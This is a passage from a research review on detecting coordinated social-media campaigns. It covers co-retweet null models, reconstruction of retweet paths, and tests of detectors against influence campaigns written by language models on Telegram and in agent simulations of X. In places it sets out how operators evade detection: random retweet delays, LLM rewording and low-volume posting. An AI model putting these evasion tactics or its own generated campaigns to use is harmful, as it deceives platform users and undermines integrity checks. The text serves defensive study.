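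Using a null model should avoid flagging many people as coordinated just because they retweet a lot of popular news. It works less well for fans of the same person or cause, because it assumes that everyone picks from the same pool of posts. Two supporters of Scottish independence pick mostly from posts that favour it, so their retweets overlap far more than the model predicts. A researcher could instead compare accounts within each community, but if a campaign produces most of a community's retweets, its behaviour becomes the baseline for that community.

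The number of comparisons is also a problem. The UK data has 58 million pairs, so about 580,000 would have a p-value below 0.01 by chance. Silva and colleagues don't correct for this, and they use their results to rank accounts, not to estimate the probability that an account is innocent.

Short time windows separate fans from automated accounts better than long ones do. Suppose a keen fan retweets 5% of a singer's posts within a minute. If two such fans act independently, both will retweet the same post within a minute about once in 400 posts, or two or three times in 1,000. Two accounts that do this hundreds of times in 1,000 posts probably run on the same software. Real fans aren't fully independent, since a notification can reach all of them at once, but the difference between two or three matches and hundreds is large enough to allow for that.

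However, most campaigns don't behave this way. Fast retweets covered only 11% of the accounts in the operations from Egypt and the UAE, and 12% in the Chinese one. An operator can also avoid detection by adding a random delay of a few minutes to each retweet, which is easy to program.

Another option is to combine several signals, because strangers who share a taste in posts are less likely to share hashtags and links as well. This can still link fans of the same singer, who share all three. Silva and colleagues multiply the p-values for the different signals, which exaggerates the evidence even if the signals are independent. Two p-values of 0.1 multiply to 0.01, but the chance of a product that low is 5.6%. Multiplying also improved accuracy very little. In their best-performing set-up, the average ROC-AUC rose from about 0.746 with only the strongest signal for each pair to 0.753 with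 the signals multiplied.

Part of the reason seems to be that campaigns divide the work among their accounts. In the Israel-Hamas data, no pair of accounts was linked by more than one signal. Pacheco and colleagues likewise found that retweets and links identified separate groups of accounts in the White Helmets data. Requiring two signals would miss such campaigns. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* accepts any one of its five signals, which raises coverage to between 84% and 97% of a campaign's accounts. But this also gives organic accounts five ways to be linked by accident, and for Egypt and the UAE the combined network did worse than four of the five signals each did alone.

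The remaining option is manual review, which is realistic for a few hundred accounts. A reviewer can notice things the similarity score doesn't measure, such as a public appeal asking people to post the same text. Such an appeal would be enough to explain the Quaker message. Reviewers can also check when the accounts were created, whether they ever post about anything else and whether their profile pictures appear elsewhere.

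Reviewers are less reliable when they have only the retweets to judge by. Pacheco and colleagues checked their White Helmets groups by hand and reported high precision, because they considered any accounts sharing many retweets suspicious in that context. This check is nearly circular, since the method also groups accounts by shared retweets. It also tests only whether the accounts were coordinated, not whether they were fake. If the consultancy's accounts had years of ordinary posts about football and the weather, a reviewer could easily take them for a group of neighbours who support the same candidate.

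## Rebuilding the path of retweets and placing coordinated accounts on it

A cluster in the co-retweet network suggests that some accounts act together, but it doesn't show how they were involved in spreading a particular claim. They may have started it, pushed it to people who would otherwise have missed it, or joined in once it was popular. To distinguish the last two cases, a researcher has to infer who passed the post to whom, because the raw data doesn't include this.

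### Linking retweeters through the accounts they follow

The usual method links each retweeter to the account they follow that shared the post most recently before them. *Prestige bias drives the viral spread of content reposted by influencers* (2024) applies a version of this rule to almost 4.9 million cascades. In the first example, a post travelled from A through B and C to D, and separately from A to E. If C follows A and B, the method correctly links C to B. But if E follows A and D, the method wrongly links E to D, because D retweeted the post after A posted it, even though E saw A's original.

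When a retweeter follows nobody who posted earlier, the method finds no link and the cascade breaks into pieces. In *Finding polarised communities and tracking information diffusion on Twitter* (2023), a study of the Irish abortion referendum, the cascades from 15,340 retweeted posts broke into 57,430 pieces, almost four per post. Using the network of who mentions whom reduced this to 24,983, though the extra links may not be correct.

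The method is also expensive. At X's prices, the lists for the blogger's 6,000 retweeters would cost $30,000 if each follows 500 accounts.

Its biggest problem is that people see many posts from accounts they don't follow. In 2023 Twitter said such posts made up 50% of its "For You" feed on average. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) found that the 2025 code still mixed posts from followed and unfollowed accounts. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), which recorded what real users saw on X, found that more than half of the posts appeared outside the home timeline. Even among followed accounts, the "most recent" rule makes less sense when the feed doesn't show the newest posts first.

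The follower-based method is probably more accurate on Bluesky than on X, because Bluesky's default feed shows posts from followed accounts in chronological order. *Out-of-Network Attention Dynamics on Bluesky* (Failla, Mesina and Rossetti, 2026) covers 173 million likes, reposts, replies and quotes from 2023. In 74.5% of cases, the user already followed the author or someone who had passed the post on. The method would find no link for the other quarter, and it could choose the wrong link in the 74.5%, since following someone shows only a possible route.

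*Did State-sponsored Trolls Shape the 2016 US Presidential Election Discourse?* (2020) keeps every route that the follower network allows instead of choosing a single link, and uses shared web addresses to connect separate cascades about the same information. Weibo, a Chinese platform, requires less guessing because the text of a repost can include the names of the people it came through. *Tabular Foundation Models for Multi-View Information Cascade Popularity Prediction* (2026) uses those names to rebuild the chains.

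### Drawing possible paths at random

DeVerna and colleagues do without follower lists. Their method treats everyone who posted or retweeted earlier as a possible source for each retweeter, and gives each of them a probability based on two assumptions. One is that people are more likely to retweet from accounts with many followers. The other is that they are more likely to retweet from accounts that shared the post recently. For a possible source *j*:

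follower share = F(*j*) / Σ F(*k*)

recency share = *t*(*j*)^−α / Σ *t*(*k*)^−α

probability = γ × follower share + (1 − γ) × recency share

Here F is an account's number of followers, *t* is the time between its post and the new retweet, and the sums cover all possible sources. A higher α favours recent posts more strongly. The weight γ ranges from 0 (recency only) to 1 (followers only).

For example, suppose that of the first four accounts (A to D), A and C have 100 followers each and B has 800. D retweets at 9:15, which is 15 minutes after A, 11 after B and 5 after C. With α = 2, the recency shares of A, B and C are proportional to 1/225, 1/121 and 1/25.

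| Possible source for D | Follower share | Recency share | Probability, γ = 0.25 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| C (the real source) | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.26 |

The most likely source changes from C to B as γ increases, and nothing in the retweet record shows which value is right.

The method then uses these probabilities to draw one source at random for each retweeter, and repeats this to produce many versions of the cascade. B must have got the post from A. With γ = 0.5, the method gives a probability of 0.81 that C got it from B and 0.43 that D got it from C, so the true chain, A to B to C to D, appears in about 35% of versions (0.81 × 0.43). A wrong version, in which C and D both got the post from B, is slightly more common at 39%.

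Even so, averaging over many versions corrects the worst fault of the raw record, which shows three retweets for A and none for B. In the average, A and B have about 1.3 retweets each and C has 0.4. On the true path, each has one.

The same assumptions limit what a researcher can conclude. If the radio presenter gets credit for much of the bus rumour's later spread, this is partly because the formula gives more credit to accounts with many followers. Citing that result as evidence that such accounts matter most would be circular.

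### How far the rankings move

DeVerna and colleagues tested nine combinations of α and γ, with 100 versions of each. They used 10,000 Twitter cascades from the week before the 2022 US midterm elections and 4,710 Bluesky cascades from March 2024. They ranked accounts by the number of retweets credited to them and compared each ranking with the one from the raw record. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that reconstruction did not change the ranking.

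| | Twitter | Bluesky |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the raw record | 0.19 to 0.33 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| Accounts that gained influence on average | 91% | 56% |

The top of the ranking also changed a great deal. On Twitter, the two lists of the most influential 5% of accounts overlapped by only about 10%, measured as the number of accounts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. At that level, two lists of 100 accounts would share about 18. Anyone who uses raw retweet counts to name the "superspreaders" of a false claim could be naming the wrong accounts.

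The low correlations are less serious than they look, because they partly reflect changes at the bottom of the list. Most people in a retweet record have only retweeted, so they tie at zero in the raw ranking. Reconstruction gives many of them a small score, which breaks the ties and reorders them. Twitter's ranking probably changed more than Bluesky's because its cascades were larger, at about 19 posts each compared with fewer than five, which left more possible sources to choose from.

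Reconstruction also changes which accounts appear to belong together. The Louvain algorithm gives slightly different communities each time it runs. Two runs on the raw Twitter data typically overlapped by about 80%, but communities in the raw and reconstructed networks overlapped by only about 25%.

DeVerna and colleagues don't claim that their method is more accurate than the follower-based one, because they had no true paths to check against. When they applied both to a well-known set of Twitter rumours, the two methods produced few of the same links in cascades of 100 or more accounts. Different runs of their own method also produced different paths. A single reconstructed path is therefore poor evidence about any particular person. A finding is more reliable if it holds across many reconstructions and a wide range of settings, for example that a group of accounts is always near the start.

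### Coordinated accounts in the 2019 UK election

*Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* uses the follower-based method to place coordinated accounts within cascades about the 2019 UK election. The researchers classified 1,192 of 205,277 retweeters as coordinated because they had the strongest co-retweet links. They selected 49,331 posts that at least one of these accounts had retweeted, and excluded any post written by a coordinated account, so the study can't show whether coordinated accounts start cascades.

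| Average | Coordinated accounts | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Steps from the author | 1.26 | 1.56 |
| Delay before retweeting | 259 minutes | 354 minutes |
| Accounts that retweeted directly from them | 0.61 | 0.53 |

The coordinated accounts retweeted clearly earlier, by about an hour and a half. They were also closer to the author, but this largely follows from being early, because an early retweeter has few earlier retweeters to be linked to. The evidence for the difference in the last row is weak. The researchers call the gap of 0.08 significant, but the coordinated accounts' average had a standard deviation of 0.12 across repeated samples.

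Being early may also have little to do with coordination, because people who are on Twitter all day tend to retweet sooner than people who check it in the evening. The researchers write that every account they considered was among the most active 1%, which would make the comparison fair. But 1% of the 1.18 million users in their data is about 12,000, far fewer than 205,277, so the comparison group seems to include ordinary users.

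To estimate how coordinated accounts affected spread, the researchers calculated how much of each cascade would lose its connection to the author if those accounts were removed. The results varied widely. Removing the 108 coordinated accounts from a cascade of 911 would cut off 82% of the others, while removing the 16 coordinated accounts from a cascade of 20 would cut off nobody else. The researchers found no consistent sign that coordinated accounts were effectively placed in cascades of any size.

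Coordinated accounts made up a larger share of small cascades than of large ones. The researchers suggest that these accounts help a post get started and that ordinary users drive its later growth. That may be true, but the pattern is also partly due to there being only 1,192 coordinated accounts. Even if all of them had joined the largest cascade, which had 9,066 accounts, they would have made up only 13% of it.

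The study also reports that as the coordinated share of a cascade rises to about half, the share of links between coordinated and other accounts also rises to about half, then levels off. The researchers conclude that adding more coordinated accounts after that brings in no more ordinary users. However, they count links in both directions, so a coordinated account retweeting an ordinary one counts the same as the reverse. Scattering the coordinated accounts at random would also produce about 50% mixed links when half of the accounts are coordinated (2 × ½ × ½). This leveling off is therefore weak evidence about how many accounts a campaign needs.

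### Comparing a campaign with its best possible placement

Di Marco and colleagues define the influence of coordinated accounts as the number of ordinary accounts that retweeted directly from one of them. They compare this number with the most that the same number of accounts could have achieved in the same cascade. Some cascades offer more opportunities than others, so a count of retweets alone doesn't show whether a campaign did well.

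Suppose B is the only coordinated account among the original five. On the true path, only C retweeted from B, so B's influence is 1. The best position for one account is A's, because B and E both retweeted from A. The campaign scores 1 out of 2, or 50%. If B and E are both coordinated, their combined influence is still 1, but two accounts in the positions of A and C would reach B, E and D, so the score falls to 33%.

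Trying every arrangement would take far too long in a large cascade. The researchers' algorithm starts with the accounts that nobody retweeted and works back towards the author. At each account, it records the best result for the branch below for every possible number of coordinated accounts, both if that account is coordinated and if it isn't. It then combines these results at the next account up, which guarantees the best answer.

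The researchers analysed 4,116 of the same 49,331 cascades, selecting those with at least 15 accounts, at least one coordinated account, and no connected piece of more than 4,000 accounts. Coordinated accounts achieved a high share of the possible influence in some small cascades, but often only about 10% in larger ones. *Post-hoc Evaluation of Nodes Influence in Information Cascades* (Di Marco, Brunetti and colleagues, 2024) had already found that the influence of coordinated accounts in these cascades was close to what random placement would produce. It also found that only about 1% of accounts in the biggest cascades were coordinated, whereas simulated cascades needed about 30% to reach maximum influence.

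The 10% figure probably makes the campaigns look less effective than they were. The benchmark can put a coordinated account in the author's position, which is usually the best one, but the sample excluded posts by coordinated accounts. Suppose 90 of 100 retweeters got a post directly from its author and the other ten got it from one coordinated account. That account did as well as any retweeter could, but its score is 10 out of the author's 90, or 11%. The comparison with random placement is fairer, since a random draw rarely picks the author.

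### State-backed operations

Di Marco and colleagues got very different results for the state-backed operations that Twitter had taken down. They had no individual cascades for these, so they simulated how a message starting from the campaign's accounts would spread through each operation's retweet network. In the simulation, each account that receives the message gets one chance to pass it to each of its past retweeters, with a 30% chance of success each time. The researchers compared how many accounts the message reached with how many it reached from two other starting groups of the same size, one from the most densely connected part of the network and one chosen at random.

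In most of the Iranian operations, and in those from Ecuador and Cuba, the campaign's accounts tended to reach more people than the well-connected group. Those from Russia, China and Thailand generally did worse. The number of campaign accounts doesn't seem to explain the differences, because its correlation with relative performance was only 0.14.

The researchers acknowledge that these results measure potential reach, since the simulation ignores timing, content and X's ranking of posts. The data may also overstate the campaigns' reach. They contain far fewer posts from each control account than from each campaign account, so retweets between campaign accounts are more likely to appear than retweets by outsiders.

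The networks also use raw retweet links, so accounts get no credit for passing on other people's posts. Operations differ in how much they rely on retweets. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026) describes one group of connected accounts in which those from Russia's Internet Research Agency mainly wrote original posts, while 62% to 68% of the Iranian accounts' posts were retweets. In the simulation, accounts like the Iranian ones can get credit only for the posts they wrote themselves.

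To check whether the difference between the UK and the state operations came from the two methods, Di Marco and colleagues extracted artificial cascades from the operations' networks and applied the placement benchmark to them. Most scored highly, apart from some very small ones. The researchers take this as evidence that the difference is real, and suggest that the UK activity may have been less effective or that the detection method may have picked the wrong accounts. But a coordinated account could be the author of the original post in the artificial cascades and not in the UK ones, which could explain much of the difference. The evidence so far shows that some state operations were well placed to spread their own posts, but it is much less clear how effective coordinated accounts are at spreading other people's posts.

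### Pushing a post through the feed

Coordinated accounts can also increase a post's reach without anyone retweeting from them. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, explain that X ranks posts by a weighted sum of the retweets, likes, replies and other reactions it predicts from past engagement. If 30 fake accounts retweet the blogger as soon as she posts, X may therefore show her post to more strangers. Those strangers would then retweet her directly, so even a perfect reconstruction of the path would not show that the 30 accounts had helped the post reach them. Outsiders can't measure this effect without X's predictions for the post.

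*Israel-Hamas War on X* reports a simpler measure that doesn't depend on the path, "coordination reliance", which is the share of an author's retweets that come from a coordinated group. Some authors depended heavily on one group, while others also had a large audience outside it. For tracing a claim, it would help to calculate this share for one post at several times, because an early push would be hard to see in the final figure. If the 30 accounts all retweet the blogger in the first hour, they make up 10% of her first 300 retweets but only 0.5% of the final 6,000.

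### Putting the steps together

The methods are more useful in combination, because each leaves open a question that another can help with. A researcher tracing one claim could proceed as follows:

1. **Find the first known post and the breaking post.** These date the claim's appearance in the data and its spread, but they don't show where it originated or whether the second author had seen the first post.
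2. **Mark the early retweeters of the breaking post.** The researcher should choose the cut-off in advance, for example the first hour, and exclude anyone who retweeted after a large account did. These accounts were early enough to have pushed the post, but they may just have been online at the time.
3. **Check whether they form a co-retweet cluster across other stories.** The researcher should leave out all posts about this claim, since the early retweeters necessarily share the breaking post. A cluster that remains is evidence of coordination but not of fakery.
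4. **Rebuild the path under several assumptions.** If many ordinary users come after the cluster in nearly every version, the cluster plausibly helped the post to spread. If the result depends on the settings, the path can't settle the question.

For the bus rumour, suppose the third step finds a cluster of 30 accounts among the blogger's 6,000 retweeters, and ten of them are among the first 300. If retweets came in random order, the expected number would be 1.5, and the chance of ten or more would be about one in a million. But people who follow the blogger closely tend to retweet her early, so the researcher should check her earlier posts. If the same ten accounts always retweet her within the hour, they may be her friends. If they had never retweeted her before and arrived together for this post, a deliberate push is much more likely.

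The first known post can then help show whether the cluster started the claim or only promoted it. If the account that posted at 8:05 belongs to the cluster, this suggests that one group introduced the claim and then promoted the blogger's version of it. If the 8:05 account has no connection to the cluster, the group may have found the blogger's post on its own and decided it was useful. If the cluster's accounts appear only after the radio presenter's retweet at 11:00, they probably just joined in, because the claim was already spreading without them.

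## Testing detection on campaigns written by language models

Rewording a campaign's posts removes matching text but not the retweets its accounts share, though some campaigns have no shared retweets. If the consultancy's 30 accounts each post their own version of the bus claim and retweet nothing, the co-retweet network does not link them. A campaign leaves a retweet trace only if its accounts retweet each other or the same posts.

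The same reasoning applies to the other signals that researchers use:

| Signal | What two accounts must share | Effect of rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Exactly the same words | Removes the signal |
| Similar wording | Many of the same words | Weakens it |
| Similar meaning | The same message | Mostly leaves it intact |
| Shared links | The same web address | None |
| Timing | The same posting times | None |
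| Co-retweets | Retweets of the same posts | None |

*Cross-National Information Attacks* (2026), a study of trolling in Korea, used GPT-5 and a smaller version of it to reword 1,000 comments. On average, the rewordings shared almost no phrases with the originals (about 0.01 on BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences from 0 to 1), but the cosine similarity between their embeddings, a rough measure of shared meaning, was still about 0.81. A classifier that sorts comments by content had an F1 of 0.84 on the originals and between 0.81 and 0.85 on the rewordings. Other methods ignore the text. *Exposing influence campaigns in the age of LLMs* looks for troll accounts using only the sequence of their sharing activity and the reactions they get.

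AI-run accounts may not behave as repetitively as older ones did. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (2022) argues that campaigns leave similar traces everywhere because hired operators don't care about the cause, so they put little effort into varying what their accounts do. Operators who use a language model can add that variety with almost no extra effort.

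Researchers can test detectors by planting campaigns, because they know exactly which accounts belong to them. An early example, *Artificial Social Media Campaign Creation for Benchmarking and Challenging Detection Approaches* (2022), used GPT-Neo, a freely available model, to add artificial campaigns to a stream of social media posts. Some of the best detectors available at the time, which group similar posts as they arrive, missed these campaigns.

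### Fictional campaigns among real Telegram channels

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) ran a much more detailed test on Telegram, where channels broadcast to subscribers and can forward each other's posts with attribution. They collected all 1.07 million messages that 195 public channels published between March and August 2025. Most were in English or Russian, and about a fifth concerned the conflicts between Israel and Gaza and between Israel and Iran.

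They then added fictional campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 channels to their copy of the data, without posting anything on Telegram. Each planted channel imitated the voice of a real one and published ten ordinary posts a day about the news. In most campaigns, it also published four posts a day promoting an invented claim, such as that a fictitious relief group was diverting aid convoys. The language model Qwen2.5-72B wrote the posts.

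The campaigns differed in whether the channels copied a text, reworded it, used two languages or restated the claim in their own borrowed voices. Some posted within five minutes of each other and others over six hours. Some shared a link. Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested 20 combinations, with three versions of each, and ran five detectors on them:

- **Identical text** looks for the same text on two channels within an hour.
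- **Shared links** looks for the same web address within an hour.
- **Timing** looks for channels that post in the same two-minute periods more often than their activity would predict.
- **Similar wording** looks for posts within six hours of each other whose weighted word lists have a cosine of at least 0.6.
- **Similar meaning** looks for posts within six hours of each other whose embeddings have a cosine of at least 0.85. The embedding model covers both English and Russian.

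The table gives ROC-AUC scores for ten of the combinations. The last column gives the precision of the similar-meaning detector among its k highest-ranked channels, where k is the number of channels in the campaign. Unless otherwise noted in the table, each campaign had ten channels, and each channel promoted the claim four times a day.

| Campaign | Identical text | Shared links | Timing | Similar wording | Similar meaning | Top-ranked precision |
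|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied, together | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Copied, spread out | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, together | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, spread out | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Same, with a shared link | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Same, five channels | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
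| Two languages, spread out | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Own voices, spread out, during the war | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Reworded, vague claim, once a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Own voices, vague claim, once a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.03 |

The first three detectors are excellent when a campaign contains the cue they detect, but otherwise do about as well as guessing. The identical-text detector scores below 0.5 on reworded campaigns, probably because real channels sometimes copied each other and the planted ones rarely did.

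Detecting similar wording works better, but it does poorly on small campaigns. It also scores higher when channels write in their own voices than when they only reword the claim, even though a change of voice should reduce the overlap. This may be due to a fault in the test, since 3% to 6% of the claim posts in the own-voice campaigns were exact duplicates because the model had failed to produce a new version.

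When the detector compares posts by meaning, it finds every campaign that promotes its claim four times a day, including those in two languages. It may not have needed to match any post with its translation to find the two-language campaigns. Five of the ten channels wrote in Russian and five in English, so each had four partners in its own language, and the five-channel campaign shows that four partners are enough for a perfect score.

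None of the five detectors uses co-retweets or their Telegram equivalent, posts that two channels both forwarded. The data would have allowed a test of such a detector, because it records which post each forward copies. But the planted channels in this part of the study seem to have published only original posts, in which case the detector could not have caught them. The results therefore do not show whether a co-retweet detector would catch a campaign that rewords its own posts and also shares other people's.

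### Why the quiet campaigns disappear

Precision fell sharply in the two campaigns that promoted their claim once a day. In the reworded campaign, an average of one of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign. In the campaign with its own voices, only one of the 30 did, counting the ten most suspicious channels in each of the three versions.

The scoring formula helps explain this. For each pair of channels, Antonakaki and Ioannidis divide the number of matching posts by √(*n*₁*n*₂), where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of original posts on the two channels. A channel's score is the sum of its five strongest ties. Suppose that every post promoting the claim matches one post on each of the other campaign channels, and that nothing else matches:

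| | Four claim posts a day | One claim post a day |
|---|---|---|
| Total posts in two weeks | 196 | 154 |
| Matching posts per pair | 56 | 14 |
| Strength of each tie | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Channel's score | 1.43 | 0.45 |

Real channels also score above zero because they cover the same events and often relay the same sources. In a sample of 100 of them over one week in July, the median score was 0.14 and a tenth scored above 0.44. A score of 1.43 stands out clearly from these, but 0.45 is about what the most similar real channels score. The few real channels that outrank the campaign fill the top of the list, so precision falls almost to zero even though the ROC-AUC stays at 0.87 or 0.94.

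The quiet campaigns were probably harder to detect mainly because of their lower volume. Both also used vague claims without distinctive names, which could have contributed, but vague claims promoted four times a day were still easy to detect.

Real campaigns may be harder to find than the planted ones. Antonakaki and Ioannidis note that their planted campaigns used new channels, whereas real operators often use accounts with a long history. The planted channels' ordinary posts also responded to the same headlines, mostly from Russian state outlets. This may have made those posts more alike than a real campaign's, giving the similar-meaning detector extra matches.

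### Who gets flagged by mistake

For campaigns that promoted their claim four times a day, a threshold that caught 80% of the campaign channels wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of organic ones. For the quiet campaign with its own voices, a threshold that caught the same share wrongly flagged 16.6% of organic channels.

These errors fell unevenly across political groups. The detector wrongly flagged 30% of channels devoted to "alternative geopolitics", 29% of those that collect open-source intelligence and 27% of those aligned with Iran. It also flagged 16% of pro-Russian channels, 2% of Palestinian and Arab ones, and none of the Israeli ones.

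Such detectors can also disadvantage Israeli channels. During the war, the similar-wording detector flagged 62.5% of them, compared with 8% of Palestinian and Arab channels. The Israeli figure represents only about five of eight channels, but the reversal suggests that errors depend on the detector and on which channels are repeating similar reports at the time. A single audit of a detector's political bias could therefore be out of date when the next crisis begins.

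Because campaign channels are rare, a 16.6% error rate also means that most flags are wrong. With *C* campaign accounts and *O* organic ones:

precision = recall × *C* / (recall × *C* + error rate × *O*)

The first row below uses the numbers from the Telegram test. The other two apply the same rates to a hypothetical platform with a million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to a campaign.

| Case | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
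|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet campaign, 10 channels among 195 organic ones | 8 | 32 | 20% |
| Illustration: quiet campaign, 1,000 accounts in a million | 800 | 165,834 | 0.5% |
| Illustration: loud campaign, 1,000 accounts in a million | 800 | 2,997 | 21% |

A person could review the 40 channels flagged in the Telegram test in a day or two and discard the 32 mistakes, but nobody could do that for 166,000 accounts. On a large platform, even the nearly perfect result for loud campaigns would mean almost four wrong flags for every correct one.

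If a co-retweet detector had the same recall and error rate as the similar-meaning detector on the quiet campaign, and the two detectors' errors were independent, requiring both signals would raise precision from 20% to 54% in the Telegram case and from 0.5% to 2.3% in the million-account case. Recall would drop from 80% to 64%. The real gain in precision would probably be smaller, because channels that relay the same sources are likely to share the same posts and also write posts with similar meanings.

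Narrowing the search first makes more sense. If a researcher examines only the first 300 retweeters of the blogger's post and 10 belong to the campaign, the same 80% and 16.6% rates give a precision of 14%, with about 56 accounts to review. That number is manageable, but the search finds only the part of the campaign that was involved in this claim.

### When a language model writes the organic posts too

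Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built the simulation that gives *TeleTwin* its name. Language-model agents played 100 of the channels, using each channel's description, sample posts and usual level of activity. The simulation replayed the real messages of another 20 state-affiliated channels. The agents received no notice that a war had started, but they wrote more about the conflict when it did, and their daily volume of posts about it correlated at 0.86 with the real figures.

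The agents were much more similar to one another than the real channels they imitated were. About half of the agents' posts concerned the conflict, compared with a quarter of the real channels' posts, and the agents were more likely to forward the same messages. Their median similar-meaning score was 6.1, about 40 times the real channels' median of 0.14. A score that high means the five strongest ties average more than 1, which is possible because one post can match several others.

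The researchers planted campaigns of ten channels in this simulation as well, and every detector failed. The detector based on similar meaning scored between 0.57 and 0.61. When it caught 80% of the campaign channels, it also flagged between 62 and 72 of the 120 organic ones, a precision of 10% to 11%. Choosing channels at random would give about 8%.

Part of the failure came from how much the planted channels posted. In the simulation they averaged 45.5 ordinary posts a day instead of ten, so the claim made up a much smaller share of what they published. By the same calculation as before, their claim posts alone would give each channel a score of about 0.40, slightly lower than for the quiet campaigns, which were already hard to find among real channels. Antonakaki and Ioannidis acknowledge that the test mixes this effect with that of the background, though they consider the background much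 more important.

They warn that the same problem could arise on real platforms as more people use language models to write their posts. It seems unlikely to be as severe there, because the simulated agents all used one model and reacted to much the same news, whereas real people use different models and write about different things. Even a smaller loss of variety could matter, since the quiet campaigns were already barely detectable.

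In some runs of the simulation, the researchers made each campaign channel's posts visible to five organic agents. Within a week, organic agents had published between 24 and 50 posts per run that restated the invented claims, but had forwarded the campaign's own posts at most five times. In runs where organic agents couldn't see the campaign, none restated its claims. A record of forwards would therefore have missed nearly all of the campaign's influence. The blogger in the bus example likewise restated the consultancy's claim in her own words.

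The organic agents that repeated a claim then became harder to distinguish from the campaign. In each run, the channels that the similar-meaning detector wrongly flagged included 6 to 11 of these agents. On a real platform, they would be the people the campaign had fooled.

People may not restate claims as often as the agents did. The researchers limited how many posts each agent could forward, and language models may rephrase what they read more readily than people do.

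### Agents that retweet each other

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) covers the behaviour that the Telegram test left out. The researchers simulated a platform like X with 50 agents, all running the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Ten belonged to a campaign to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 had profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Half of those 40 shared the campaign's politics and the rest opposed them.

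The researchers compared three conditions, with three runs of 50 rounds each. In the first, the campaign agents had the same goal but didn't know who else was working on it. In the second, they had a list of their teammates. In the third, they also reviewed their results every five rounds and suggested strategies, which another agent combined into a shared plan.

| Average | Same goal only | Teammates known | Shared plan | Organic agents |
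|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaign agents' retweets that went to each other | 82% | 96% | 94% | |
| Co-retweet similarity | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Similarity in meaning between posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61 to 0.63 |
| Retweets by organic agents per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 | |

The campaign agents left a strong trace in their retweets in every condition, even when they didn't know who their teammates were. If they had retweeted at random, only 18% of their retweets would have been of each other's posts, because each had nine teammates among the 49 other agents. Their co-retweet similarity, a weighted cosine like the one researchers use on real campaigns, was about three times that of the organic agents.

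Some of this follows from the task. At the start, only the campaign agents knew the hashtag, so the only posts an agent could retweet to promote it were its teammates'. A campaign that spreads a claim already in circulation would have more posts to retweet.

The organic baseline may also be too low for a fair comparison, because the published figure of 0.11 doesn't separate the two political camps. If it averages all pairs of organic agents, just over half of those pairs come from opposite camps. If opponents never retweeted the same post, the average within each camp would be about 0.23, not far below the campaign's 0.28. The actual within-camp average is probably between 0.11 and 0.23, and comparing the campaign with that average would better test whether co-retweets can tell a campaign from a community.

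Orlando and colleagues emphasise that agents who knew their teammates coordinated almost as closely as agents with a shared plan, and say this coordination emerged without explicit guidelines. However, according to their appendix, the instructions in the second condition included "explicit instructions for coordination", which makes the increase from the first condition less surprising. The first condition is better evidence of spontaneous coordination, since those agents shared only a goal.

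The study measures coordination but doesn't test a detector. A higher average similarity doesn't show how many campaign agents a given threshold would catch, or how many organic agents it would flag. With only 50 agents, the study also has far fewer posts than a real platform, so any two agents are more likely to retweet the same one.

The campaign agents weren't trying to avoid detection. The results suggest that language-model agents working towards a common goal tend to leave a retweet trace by default, but they don't show what would happen if the operator tried to prevent it.

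### Adding up the scores of an AI-text detector

Another way to find these campaigns is to look for signs that a language model wrote the posts, but this is difficult for any single post. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) cites research in which people recognised AI text 50% to 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, and describes automated detection as unreliable on short texts.

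The automated results vary widely with the conditions. *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024) used a detector designed for posts on X, which had a precision of 0.87 to 0.97 on its validation data. The researchers deliberately favoured precision over recall. *SiBot* (2026) warns that tests on familiar data are optimistic, because detectors perform much worse on reworded text or text from a new model. *ARB* (2026) cites a test in which detectors that were almost perfect on ChatGPT's original answers lost 12 to 13 percentage points on translated, summarised or paraphrased versions.

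Other evidence is more encouraging. *AI-generated language remains systematically distinguishable from human communication* (2026) trained a classifier on pairs of human and AI replies to the same message, so that it couldn't rely on differences in topic. In the Telegram simulation, a simple classifier separated the agents' posts from the real channels' posts with a ROC-AUC of 0.96. Antonakaki and Ioannidis suggest that style might therefore help to expose AI-written campaigns in real data, but they didn't test this on the planted campaigns.

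A weak detector can still be useful if a researcher adds up its results over many posts. Grimme, Pohl and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in Transformation*, found that unreliable classifiers could reveal a campaign as long as it spread a large amount of artificial content at once.

Suppose a detector flags 70% of AI posts and 10% of human ones. In an hour with 1,000 human posts about the election, it would flag about 100, and the number would usually vary by chance between 80 and 120. If a campaign wrote 100 of the 1,000 posts, the detector would flag about 160, far outside that range. If the campaign wrote only ten, it would flag about 106, which is within the range, so this method also has trouble detecting campaigns that post little.

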